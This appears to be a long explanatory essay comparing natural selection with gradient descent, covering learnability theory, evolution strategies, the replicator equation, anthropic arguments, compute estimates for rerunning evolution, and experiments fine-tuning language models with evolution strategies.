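The guess is right four times out of eight, so its correlation with the truth is zero, even though it contains one of the connected switches. Every other wrong set of switches also scores exactly zero, so selection cannot favor one over another until a mutation happens to produce the complete answer.

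With 100 switches, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Choosing guesses more cleverly doesn't help much. Reyzin's general bound is that, for d functions that don't correlate with one another, a learner needs at least (dτ² − 1)/2 queries, where τ is the tolerance. If τ is 0.001, 100 switches require more than 6 × 10²³ queries.

A learner with access to individual examples can solve for the answer. The variables a, b and c represent the three switches, with 1 for connected and 0 for not connected. The light is off when only A and B are up, so a + b is even. It is on when only B and C are up, so b + c is odd. It is off when all three are up, so a + b + c is even. The first and third facts give c = 0, so the second gives b = 1, and the first then gives a = 1. This method is Gaussian elimination, and for 100 switches it typically needs slightly more than 100 random examples and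 around a million steps of arithmetic.

Parity shows how much information a score can throw away, but it's a weak argument against evolution in particular. Gaussian elimination solves parity, but it breaks down if even a few of the examples are wrong, and Reyzin lists it among the very few algorithms that have no counterpart using statistical queries. Most other standard methods, including a slightly noisy form of gradient descent, do have such a counterpart, so they fail on parity too.

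### Functions that evolve only in some environments

Evolution can also fail to learn easier functions, depending on how often each circumstance occurs. A conjunction is true only when every variable in a chosen group is true. For example, a cell may need to make a protein only when three other proteins are all present. Conjunctions are evolvable if all circumstances are equally common. In 2008 Feldman and Valiant asked whether conjunctions are evolvable under every distribution of circumstances.

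*Weak Evolvability Equals Strong Evolvability* (Yu and Zhou, 2009) argues that if evolution can find rules slightly better than chance, it can also find accurate ones. The argument relies on boosting, which combines many such weak rules into an accurate one, giving extra weight each time to the cases that earlier rules got wrong. Evolution can find a weak rule for conjunctions under any distribution, and boosting was supposed to turn such rules into an accurate one.

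Two years later, Feldman (2011) proved the opposite in *Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions*. For each conjunction of k variables, the proof constructs a nearly uniform distribution under which the conjunction no longer correlates with any parity of up to k/3 variables. It correlates only with parities of larger groups, and there are too many of those to check. To reach very high accuracy with n variables, a learner that makes q queries with tolerance τ needs q/τ² to be at least (n/8k)^(k/3)/16. This bound grows faster than any fixed power of n if k grows with n.

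The two papers can't both be right, and Feldman's is more convincing. Its argument is short and explicit, and Reyzin's later survey accepts its conclusion that correlational queries are strictly weaker than general ones when the distribution is unknown. Feldman points out that the result also rules out traditional boosting with correlational queries. The weak point in Yu and Zhou's argument is probably the step that removes queries about the circumstances alone. Boosting reweights circumstances, which requires information about how common they are that a performance score doesn't provide.

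Feldman's result is narrower than it may sound. Under a nearly uniform distribution, a conjunction of 30 variables is true only a few times in a billion, so an organism that always responds "no" is almost always right. Evolution just can't efficiently close the small remaining gap in accuracy.

The obstacle also largely disappears with a more informative score. Cells can make intermediate amounts of a protein, so suppose responses can lie anywhere between −1 and +1 and performance depends on the squared distance from the ideal response. *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (Feldman, 2010) explains that evolution can then learn everything that is learnable with general statistical queries.

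Feldman's 2011 paper shows how selection can learn a linear threshold function, which adds up weighted variables and checks whether the total passes a threshold. Conjunctions are a special case. Each mutation adds or subtracts a small multiple of a single variable. While the current function is still inaccurate, at least one of these mutations always reduces the squared error by a minimum amount. With 100 variables, a required error of 0.1 and a margin of 0.1 between the totals and the threshold, learning takes at most nine million successful mutations from a function that always responds 0, which is slow but feasible. The proof shows that one of the available mutations always points partly along the gradient, so selection succeeds here by approximating gradient descent.

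### What gradient descent can reach

Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that gradient descent can learn more than statistical query algorithms can if it processes one example at a time. It can then learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parities. It can't learn parities efficiently if it uses noisy gradients averaged over all the data.

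Developers usually average each gradient over a batch of examples, rather than using one example or all of them. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that what gradient descent can then learn depends on the batch size b and the precision ρ, which is the size of the steps to which the computer rounds each gradient. If ρ is smaller than 1/(8b), gradient descent can simulate any method of learning from examples. If bρ² is large enough, it can do no more than statistical queries can. Its exact power between these conditions is unknown.

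Fine precision matters because it lets the network recover individual examples from an average. Suppose a batch has 100 examples and the gradient gives the fraction that have some property. The true fraction must be a multiple of 0.01, so a value accurate to better than 0.005 gives the exact count. The procedure then adds further conditions until only one example in a batch fits, and reads off that example bit by bit. A batch of 1,000 needs only about 13 bits of precision, and a batch of a million about 23. But Abbe and colleagues note that developers often train deep networks with only a few bits, which can limit training with large batches to what statistical-query algorithms can learn.

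The theorem is about specially constructed networks. To simulate Gaussian elimination, for example, the designer builds a circuit for it into the network and sets the starting weights to match, and gradient descent then supplies the circuit with examples. Nobody should expect an ordinary network to learn Gaussian elimination on its own. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that gradient descent from ordinary random starting weights fails on any function that is almost uncorrelated with networks initialized that way. The theorem therefore bounds what is possible and doesn't predict what happens in practice. The same is true of Feldman's theorem about evolution, which relies on equally contrived mutations.

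With that caution, the comparison favours gradient descent. Abbe and colleagues also proved that it can simulate any statistical-query method at any batch size, provided the gradients are precise enough for the queries. Evolution in Valiant's original model needs only a restricted kind of statistical query, so gradient descent can learn anything that can evolve in that model, and selection isn't necessary.

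### The price of estimating a gradient by trial

An evolution strategy has to estimate the gradient from scores. It adds a random number to each of the n parameters and scores the result, then subtracts the same numbers and scores that. Let w be the parameters, R the reward and σ the size of the perturbation. Let ε be a list of n independent random numbers with a bell-curve distribution, mean 0 and variance 1. From N such pairs, the estimate of the gradient is the average of

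ε × [R(w + σε) − R(w − σε)] / 2σ

If the reward is linear near w, with gradient g, the fraction equals ε·g, the sum of each random number in ε times the matching entry of g. Each pair then contributes ε(ε·g) to the estimate. The product of two different entries of ε averages 0 and the square of one entry averages 1, so the estimate averages to g.

Single estimates scatter widely around that average. To see how widely, turn the axes so that g points along the first one. The squared length of one contribution is |g|² × ε₁² × (ε₁² + ε₂² + … + εₙ²). The fourth power of ε₁ averages 3, and each of the other n − 1 products averages 1, which makes (n + 2)|g|² in total. Subtracting the squared length of the correct answer, |g|², leaves (n + 1)|g|². Averaging N independent pairs divides this by N:

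mean squared error = (n + 1)/N × |g|²

| Parameters | Typical error from one pair | Pairs for an error as long as the gradient | Pairs for an error a tenth as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 times the gradient's length | 1,001 | 100,100 |
| 1 billion | 31,600 times the gradient's length | About 1 billion | About 100 billion |

Backpropagation needs only one forward and one backward pass, however many parameters there are. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) proves a slightly more general formula for a method that compresses each perturbation so that applying it takes much less computation. For a square block of parameters 4,096 wide, the strongest compression adds only 0.098% to the squared error. However, the method doesn't reduce the number of trials.

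A very noisy gradient estimate can still be useful. On a perfectly linear slope, the noise cancels out over many steps. Where the reward curves, random sideways movement loses some of what the forward movement gained. Suppose the curvature is L in every direction. A step of size η along the exact gradient g gains η|g|² − ½Lη²|g|². With n parameters and N pairs, noise multiplies the loss term by 1 + (n + 1)/N. With the best step size in each case, the evolution strategy makes 1/(1 + (n + 1)/N) of the progress of an exact gradient step. For 1,000 parameters, one pair therefore gives about a thousandth of that progress, and 1,001 pairs give half.

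If the reward curves in only a few directions, the number of those directions replaces n in this calculation. This may help explain how Kaya and Hashemi could use evolution strategies to adjust language models with up to 14 billion parameters. The formula gives the amount of work needed to get an accurate gradient, which some tasks don't require.

### Mutation as noisy gradient descent

Even the simplest kind of mutation and selection follows the gradient on average. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) analyses a single network whose parameters all receive small random changes of typical size σ. The algorithm keeps the changes if they reduce the error U. If they increase it by ΔU, the algorithm keeps them with probability e^(−βΔU), where a larger β means stricter selection.

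As the mutations become very small, the parameters move like this:

dx/dt = −(βσ²/2) × ∇U + noise

∇U is the gradient of the error, so this is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2 and added noise. If selection rejects every harmful mutation, the parameters still drift in the steepest downhill direction, at a speed of σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ per mutation, however steep the slope. This happens because selection filters out uphill movement, while movement across the gradient is equally likely to go either way and averages out.

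Evolution and gradient descent move in the same direction on average, but evolution is much less efficient because nearly all of a mutation's movement is perpendicular to the gradient. A mutation of n parameters has a typical length of σ√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the change to each parameter. The average downhill progress is about 1.3% of that length with 1,000 parameters and about 0.0013% with a billion.

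The correspondence also holds without a population, since it needs only one network and its latest mutant. If evolution can do more than approximate gradient descent, it must be because of features this simple scheme lacks. Whitelam and colleagues note that more complicated schemes, such as those that mutate a network's wiring or let members of a population communicate, don't reduce to simple gradient descent.

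### Reinforcement learning as selection

The likeness also runs the other way, and some reinforcement learning turns out to be selection in a strict mathematical sense. Biologists use the replicator equation to describe how types spread in a population when nothing mutates. Let pᵢ be the share of type i, fᵢ its fitness, and f̄ the average fitness, which is the sum of all the pᵢfᵢ. Then

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

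A type grows if it is fitter than average and shrinks if it is less fit.

Now suppose one system chooses among several actions, taking action i with probability pᵢ and receiving a reward of fᵢ for it. The system stores an adjustable number θᵢ for each action and makes pᵢ proportional to e^(θᵢ). The expected reward is again f̄, and its rate of change with respect to θᵢ is pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

Policy gradient, a common form of reinforcement learning, changes each θᵢ in proportion to that rate. Natural policy gradient first corrects for the fact that equal changes in θᵢ don't have equal effects on the probabilities. The correction divides by a matrix called the Fisher information. Its entries are pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on the diagonal and −pᵢpⱼ elsewhere. Multiplying this matrix by the list of fitnesses gives pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄) for every i, so dividing by it gives back the fitnesses, apart from a constant that has no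 effect on the probabilities. Each θᵢ therefore changes at the rate fᵢ − f̄. In general, pᵢ changes at pᵢ times the difference between the rate for θᵢ and the average rate, and the average of fᵢ − f̄ is zero. The result is

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

which is the replicator equation.

The correction makes a large difference when good actions are rare. Suppose one of two actions earns a reward of 1 and has a probability of 1%, while the other earns nothing. At the same learning rate, ordinary policy gradient raises the good action's probability at a rate of 0.0002, while natural policy gradient raises it at 0.0099, about 50 times faster.

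The replicator equation also implies that average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change* (2012) interprets this variance as the information a population gains about its environment, and connects it to Fisher information and Bayesian updating. For a task scored pass or fail, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of passing. It is 0.25 when a system passes half the time, about 0.01 when it passes once in a hundred attempts, and 0 when it never passes. A system therefore learns nothing from a task if all its attempts fail, which is another form of the difficulty with parity.

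So the trial claim is literally true of this kind of reinforcement learning. But the "population" is a set of possible actions inside one system, each with a probability, so the result doesn't show that developers need many competing systems. The replicator equation also only redistributes probability among existing choices, and the exact match requires a separate adjustable number for each choice. In a neural network, the same parameters affect many choices, so learning goes beyond pure selection when the network generalises and a reward for one answer also changes the probability of related answers it hasn't tried.

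### How much selection can learn in a generation

By a rough argument, natural selection proceeds at about one bit per generation, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If a population doubles every generation and the less fit half then dies, survival gives one bit about each survivor, namely that it was in the fitter half. The geneticist Motoo Kimura reached this figure in 1961. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) gives a limit of log₂(N/2) bits per generation for a species whose pairs have N offspring on average, so four offspring allow one bit and eight allow two.

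The physicist David MacKay reached a much higher figure for species that reproduce sexually. In his 1999 model, a genome has G bits, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. With mutation alone, the population gains up to about one bit per generation. With recombination, it gains on the order of √G bits. The number of good bits in random genomes has a standard deviation of ½√G. Removing the worse half raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, and recombination then restores most of the variation for the next round. For a genome of 10⁸ bits, Worden's figure for humans, the gain is roughly 4,000 bits in the first generation.

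Worden, defending a limit he first published in 1995, calls MacKay's assumption about fitness absurd because many biological parts work only in combination. If a chain of chemical reactions needs five enzymes and one is useless, four good ones don't give 80% of the benefit. This is a fair criticism of MacKay's model as a picture of whole organisms, but it doesn't show that one bit is a universal limit.

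Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, derived a more general bound. The information gained in a generation can't exceed the population size times a measure of how much fitness varies. This limit doubles if selection acts on both parents. They also found that, for a given amount of fitness variation, selection gains the most information when it acts weakly on each of many places in the genome, which is closer to MacKay's account than to Worden's.

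Part of the disagreement is about what to count. MacKay counts good bits in the genome, Worden counts information expressed in bodies and behaviour, and Hledík and colleagues measure how far selection shifts a population from where chance would have taken it. Peck (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, proposes another measure, so biologists evidently haven't settled on one.

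The limit chosen greatly affects how much selection could have contributed to human intelligence. If a generation lasts 20 years, two million years contain 100,000 generations. At one bit per generation, selection could have added at most 100,000 bits (12.5 kilobytes) for the whole body in that time. Worden concludes that the human brain contains very little new design information compared with what other mammals' brains already had. At 10,000 bits per generation, the limit that Worden attributes to MacKay's model, selection could have filled the entire 10⁸-bit genome in 10,000 generations.

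Pretraining can take in information much faster than either rate. If a model gives the actual next word a probability of one in eight, seeing that word supplies three bits, and a large text collection contains trillions of words. Rewards carry much less information, as Turing pointed out, and a pass-or-fail score supplies at most one bit per attempt. These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn and don't measure how much it keeps. The comparison also leaves out the work people did to write the text.

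### Where the tasks come from

All these results start from a task that somebody has already specified. In Valiant's model, the ideal function and the distribution of circumstances come from outside. The evolution strategy is given its reward, and the replicator equation, as used here, has fixed fitnesses. Kanade and colleagues let the ideal function change over time and proved that any evolvable set of functions can also evolve in a way that tracks the change if it is slow enough. But the evolving organism does nothing to cause that change.

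In nature, organisms are part of one another's environment. When predators become faster, slower prey that used to survive no longer do, and as the prey improve, different predators do well. The open-environment claim is about this continuing supply of new challenges. A theorem that compares two ways of solving a given problem can't show whether general intelligence needs such a supply, or whether people could provide a good enough one.

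Valiant's model also leaves out learning during an organism's lifetime. Its organisms respond to each circumstance in a fixed way, and selection can't efficiently find the right response to a parity problem. But an animal that could remember examples and reason about them might work out in an afternoon which switches control a light. Selection would then have to find a brain that can learn, rather than the answer to each problem. Whether small mutations can lead to such a brain depends on whether the steps along the way bring some advantage, which depends on the problems its ancestors faced.

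## What the biological record shows

Natural selection produced a brain that can learn in human beings, the only natural example of general intelligence. This single case shows that selection can be enough, but it is only a weak hint that selection is necessary. The first intelligent species on any planet has no designer, so it must come from a natural process. Before people built any thinking machines, they would therefore have found only evolved intelligence, even if engineering it were far easier.

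### The argument that AI should be feasible

Hans Moravec and David Chalmers, among others, have argued that because blind evolution produced human intelligence, clever engineers can probably do the same before long. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two versions of this argument. The first is that the problem can't be extremely difficult, without specifying a method for solving it. The second is that engineers could run selection again on sufficiently fast computers.

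Both versions assume that human intelligence wasn't extraordinarily hard to evolve. Everyone who asks whether this is true lives on a planet where it did evolve. That would be the case if there were a smooth path from the simplest nervous systems to human brains and most planets with life followed it. It would also be the case if there were no such path and only one living planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ got there by luck. The evidence looks favourable to observers either way, which is called an observation selection effect.

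The evolution of general intelligence on Earth does not show that selection is sufficient to produce it. Any observers who evolved would find that evolution had worked on their planet, however unlikely that was. If Earth was very lucky, a faithful rerun would almost certainly fail. This is a problem for Clune's claim that the evolutionary approach is the only one certain to work, because he based it on evolution having already worked on Earth.

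### What an observer can infer from existing

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main approaches with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. You find that you're in one of the first ten rooms and have to guess how the coin landed.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of a relevant group, here everyone God created. Heads made it certain that you would be in the first ten rooms, while tails gave you a 1% chance, so finding yourself there makes the odds 100 to 1 for heads. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence that there are many people. That makes the odds 100 to 1 for tails before you learn your room number, so learning that you are in the first ten rooms brings them back to even.

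The self-indication assumption favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily, by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because there would then be that many times more observers like us. Fossil evidence could not outweigh a factor that large. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong empirical conclusion from almost no observation. The assumption also makes it certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, provided that possibility had a nonzero prior probability.

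Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the fact that people evolved is no evidence of how difficult their evolution was. The useful evidence comes from things that weren't necessary for human observers to exist.

### Crows, octopuses and the time left over

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses later evolved large central nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows and ravens split from the human line about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which split from the human line about 100 million years ago, are also impressively intelligent.

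Human existence didn't depend on any of these animals being clever, so Shulman and Bostrom count them as evidence that getting from a primitive nervous system to a fairly intelligent animal doesn't take extraordinary luck.

The evidence is incomplete for both the early and late stages of the evolution of intelligence. All these lineages inherited neurons, which evolved only once in Earth's history, and perhaps some obscure genetic mechanism that mattered later. Eyes, similarly, developed separately in many lineages, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins that a common ancestor already had. No second species has reached human-level intelligence, but people have driven all the other hominids extinct and taken over the niche, so an intelligent species might expect to find itself alone even if intelligence were easy to evolve. Crow or octopus brains may also work in a way that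 doesn't scale up, much as a chess program's methods don't extend to other tasks.

The timing of intelligence on Earth also suggests that it didn't require hundreds of hard steps. A step in evolution is "hard" if it would take longer, on average, than the planet stays habitable. Robin Hanson compares this to picking several locks within an hour. Among people who succeed, the hard locks all take about equally long on average, and about that much time is left at the end. Earth is roughly 4.5 billion years old and may have 1.1 billion habitable years left, so intelligence appeared about 80% of the way through. If intelligence requires *n* hard steps, the chance that a planet where it evolves gets there this early is about 0.8ⁿ. That's 21% for seven steps and 1% for twenty, so a series of hundreds is very unlikely.

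This limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one was. A single step with an average wait of a trillion years would still fit the record. Brandon Carter, who developed the model, used the timing to argue that intelligence is probably rare. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence gives the evolutionary argument perhaps moderate support under the self-sampling assumption, which seems about right. The animal examples make it more plausible that selection works reliably, but because they all come from selection, they provide no evidence about the alternatives.

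### The cost of running evolution again

If general intelligence did not evolve mainly by luck, the next question is how much computing a rerun of evolution would need. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer.

Shulman and Bostrom estimate the computing power needed to simulate a billion years of animal neural activity in one year. They assume 10¹⁹ insects with 100,000 neurons each, then multiply by ten to cover all other animals, for a total of 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating one neuron for one second takes about 1,000 operations with a simple model and 1.2 million with a realistic one, and more abstract or more detailed models extend the range in both directions. They estimate that the simulation would need 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second for a year, though the inputs they list give about 10³⁴ for the lower end. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the published range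 totals 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP.

Ajeya Cotra made the best-known estimate of how much computation evolution used, in a 2020 draft report on when AI might become as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor's nervous system did about as much computation as a nematode worm's, and that about 10²¹ such creatures were alive at any time. At 10⁴ operations per second each for 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is 10⁴¹ FLOP. Using this total as an estimate of the computation needed to develop AI also requires assuming that human-designed methods are about as efficient as natural selection. Cotra gave this "evolution anchor" a weight of only 10% in the forecast.

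Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected criticisms of Cotra's figure and tried to avoid counting neurons by basing alternative estimates on the energy Earth receives from the Sun. These estimates depend on the assumed efficiency of converting that energy into computation.

Training runs are much smaller. Epoch AI estimated 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.5 and, more speculatively, 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Claude Opus 4. It put Grok 4, the largest run it knew of, at about 5 × 10²⁶. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ for GPT-6 Astra. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic has stated that most of its frontier models used no more than 10²⁶. According to a reply there, the statement covers only most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest may have used more.

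Taking 10²⁷ as a round figure for a very large current run, the gaps look like this:

| Basis of the estimate | Total FLOP | Orders of magnitude above 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, mostly in insects (Shulman and Bostrom) | 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ | 11.5 to 24.5 |
| Worm-like nervous systems (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ | 14 |
| Solar energy, converted as efficiently as a human body does it (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 2 × 10⁴⁰ | 13 |
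| Solar energy, converted at the theoretical limit (Ege Erdil) | 10⁴⁵ | 18 |
| Simulation of the whole Earth, molecule by molecule | 10⁶⁰ | 33 |

Benchmark-based estimates of training compute are typically off by a factor of about two, which hardly matters when the gap between evolution and a current training run is a factor of 100 trillion. The size of that gap depends much more on what counts as evolution. Nearly all the computation in these totals took place in worms and insects. If we count only human ancestors since the split from chimpanzees, with at most ten million alive at a time and 10¹⁵ operations per second per brain, the total over six million years is no more than about 2 × 10³⁶ operations. That is nine orders of magnitude above a current run instead of fourteen, but it leaves out the evolution that produced the chimpanzee-like ancestor.

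Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Another twenty years at that pace would bring a single run to 10⁴¹ FLOP, though it seems very unlikely that anyone could sustain it.

### How much of evolution could engineers skip?

Much of evolution's search was probably unnecessary for producing intelligence. Evolution had no such goal, and selection often worked against better brains because they use energy and slow down growth. Much of the selection was also for other things, such as immune defenses against constantly evolving parasites, and mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring. An engineer could breed for problem-solving directly, with tests that get harder gradually.

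Shulman and Bostrom can't say how much computation this would save, and suggest it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. With a gap of 14 orders of magnitude, a saving of 5 would leave the project needing a billion times more computation than is available, while a saving of 25 would make it easily feasible. These estimates therefore rule out a faithful rerun of evolution for now, but a rerun that takes shortcuts might still be possible.

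If general intelligence requires an open environment, simulating that environment may take more computation than simulating the brains. The estimates based on neuron counts don't include bodies or surroundings. Ahuja and Schmidt report widely different estimates of what an environment would add. In one, it adds between 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and 4 × 10²⁹ or more, which still leaves the total at about 10⁴¹. The molecular simulation in the table is at the other extreme. Engineers could use the real world, as evolution did, by building robots. But the robots would have to live in real time, and Shulman and Bostrom think important steps might then take millions of years to repeat. They also doubt that imitating nature closely is the best way to evolve intelligence, and expect an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning to be more efficient. If they're right, it would be an advantage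 to have a designer choose the challenges.

Current models also start from human writing, so the gap reflects how much less computation it takes to train a model now than to repeat the whole history that produced that writing. It doesn't measure how much better gradient descent is than selection at the same task.

### What fits in a genome

Evolution shaped the genome, the genome guides the growth of the brain, and the brain then learns from experience. Knowledge of chemistry or chess comes from that learning, not from evolution. Selection acts on the genome, and brain growth and learning influence selection only through their effects on survival and reproduction.

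The human genome is too small to list every connection in the brain. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each one of four letters and so worth two bits, for a total of 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. A brain has nearly 10¹¹ neurons and something like 10¹⁴ connections between them. Identifying one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a list of where each connection goes would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is around 600,000 times more than the genome could hold, even if it encoded nothing else.

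The genome can't hold the brain's full wiring diagram, so it must hold compact rules for growing one. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this the genomic bottleneck. He argues that these rules still give animals much of their ability at birth, and that animals depend less on clever learning than AI researchers tend to think. A newborn foal, for example, can walk within hours, after little practice.

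The numbers fit two different conclusions. Evolution may have spent hundreds of millions of years finding an exceptionally good set of rules, in which case people may struggle to find it by other means. Or the essential rules may be few and simple enough to write by hand. The size of the genome limits how much information evolution could encode in it, but it doesn't show how hard that information was to discover, because even a short set of rules, like a short password, can take a very long time to find.

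Cotra's report also estimates the compute for an intermediate case, in which gradients are used to search for rules as compact as those evolution found. The estimate assumes that the model has about as many parameters as the genome has bytes, and that each piece of feedback takes years of experience because the benefits of learning well appear only over a long time. Epoch AI gives the median as about 10³³ FLOP, eight orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor and six above a current training run. This estimate and the evolution anchor are both guesses based on assumptions about efficiency, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much compute gradients save.

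Some of the brain's complexity may also be there only because blind mutation had to produce it. Single-celled organisms make many more enzymes than they need in any one environment. This uses extra resources, but it gives mutation many ways to reach a working metabolism. Something similar happens in a toy problem with logic gates. Four gates are enough to produce every possible mapping from four inputs to four outputs, but evolution gets stuck with so few, while with sixteen it can move from one working circuit to another. If brains became general in a similar way, by accumulating many tools that could connect in many combinations, then part of their design is there only because they had to evolve. Engineers, who can design deliberately, might be able to leave that part out. But there may be no grand theory behind the tools, in which case engineers would have to collect them too.

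### Engineers in evolution's place

*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* proposes that engineers will take over evolution's role by writing the equivalent of the genome. It compares the genome to the code for training an agent, a person's lifetime of learning to the training run, and an adult's thinking to the trained agent.

The author rejects the evolutionary picture only where three conditions all hold: an automated search finds an inner algorithm, the search does most of the design work, and the inner algorithm is generally intelligent without further help from the search. The author accepts cases where only two hold. For example, developers may well let a search choose the number of layers in a network they designed. A machine might also keep learning for as long as it runs, as people do, and so always rely on the learning process.

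The argument rests partly on how much computation a search would need. Automated design is worthwhile for a program that takes little computation to run but is too complicated for anyone to write, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on a few general principles, and one run can occupy a supercomputer for weeks. An automated search over learning algorithms would need a run like that for every candidate. The author adds that people, not automated searches, invented every well-known learning algorithm.

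In-context learning, a finished language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, is a difficult case. The author grants that GPT-3, an early large language model, learns in a sense as information passes through its layers, and that an automated search produced this ability, but doesn't think it's the right kind of learning for AGI. That dismissal may be too quick, because if training a network to predict text also gives it a way of learning, then a search has designed a learning algorithm as a by-product, without a separate training run for each candidate. But that search was gradient descent on a single network, so the author could be wrong about what designs the learner without this supporting the claim about populations.

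### Is pretraining more like evolution or childhood?

Buckman, as mentioned earlier, compares training to evolution, while the "genome as code" picture compares it to a lifetime of learning. Zador remarked that "supervised evolution" might be about as accurate a name for the training of artificial networks as "supervised learning". The comparison looks different depending on which feature one picks:

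| | Evolution | A human lifetime | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genomes in a population | Connections in one brain | Parameters of one network |
| Source of feedback | Survival and reproduction | The senses, rewards and other people | The error on each predicted word |
| Rough computation | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP for large recent models, including later training |
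| What carries over | About 750 megabytes of genome | Whatever others learn from the person | The entire trained network |

The lifetime figure assumes 10¹⁵ operations per second for 32 years. On that assumption, a large training run uses about a thousand lifetimes of computation, which is much closer to one person's learning than to evolution. Training is further from childhood in the amount of experience than this comparison suggests, since GPT-3 trained on 300 billion word fragments, which would take a person roughly 3,000 years to read.

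Two interviews with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 brought the disagreement to a wider audience. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described pretraining as a crude but practical stand-in for evolution. Animals are born with a lot already built in, and pretraining gives a network a starting point for other kinds of training. Karpathy also stressed that these networks aren't much like animals, because they come from imitating human text. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objected to comparing pretraining with childhood because, in Sutton's view, animals and infants learn by acting and seeing what happens, and nature doesn't supply them with correct answers to copy.

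Sutton has a point about animals, but human children also learn a great deal from other people. Pretraining has an advantage here that evolution lacked, because developers can train models on culture that already exists. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* describes culture as a chicken-and-egg problem for early humans, who had no reason to share ideas if nobody was listening and no reason to listen if nobody was sharing.

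Pretraining has no breeding population under any of these comparisons. If it corresponds to evolution, gradient descent on one network already does at least some of what selection did. If it is closer to a lifetime of learning, the engineers have supplied what the genome supplies. It is more useful to ask whether evolution gave people something that neither the engineers nor the text provides. The best candidate is the ability to learn an unfamiliar job from a few months of experience instead of thousands of years of reading. Selection had hundreds of millions of years to improve how animals learn, and it acted on results over whole lifetimes. Training on next-word errors gives immediate feedback and rewards that ability only indirectly, so producing it may take a different kind of training, though not necessarily one with a population.

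## Experiments comparing evolved networks with gradient-trained ones

Researchers can train neural networks by selection or by gradient descent and compare how well they perform and how they work inside, though nobody can rerun the history of life with gradient descent in place of selection.

In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues used an evolution strategy to train deep networks on Atari games and control tasks. The networks did about as well as ones trained by reinforcement learning but needed more experience. The same year, Felipe Petroski Such and colleagues got encouraging results with a genetic algorithm that used mutation without recombination, on networks with up to about four million parameters. Few people expected these methods to extend to language models, because estimating the gradient accurately takes roughly as many trials as the network has parameters.

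### Thirty copies of a language model

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied an evolution strategy to every parameter of language models with up to eight billion of them. The models had already gone through pretraining. Each round of further training, or fine-tuning, works like this:

1. Make 30 copies of the current model and add a small random number to every parameter of each copy.
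2. Have the copies answer training questions, always choosing the likeliest next word, so that differences in score come only from the changed parameters.
3. Subtract the average score from each copy's score and divide by the standard deviation. A copy that did better than average now has a positive score, and one that did worse has a negative score.
4. Multiply each copy's random changes by its new score, average the 30 results, and add a small multiple of that average to the current model.
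5. Discard the copies and start again from the updated model.

The method saves a lot of memory by not running backpropagation. It also doesn't have to store the random changes, because it can recreate them from the random number generator's starting number, or seed.

Qiu and colleagues mainly compared against GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO has one model write several answers to a question, scores them, and uses backpropagation to make the words in the above-average answers more likely. They also tested PPO, an older reinforcement learning method.

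The test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to reach a target by combining given numbers. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. These are some of the results, as percentages of puzzles solved:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
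| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

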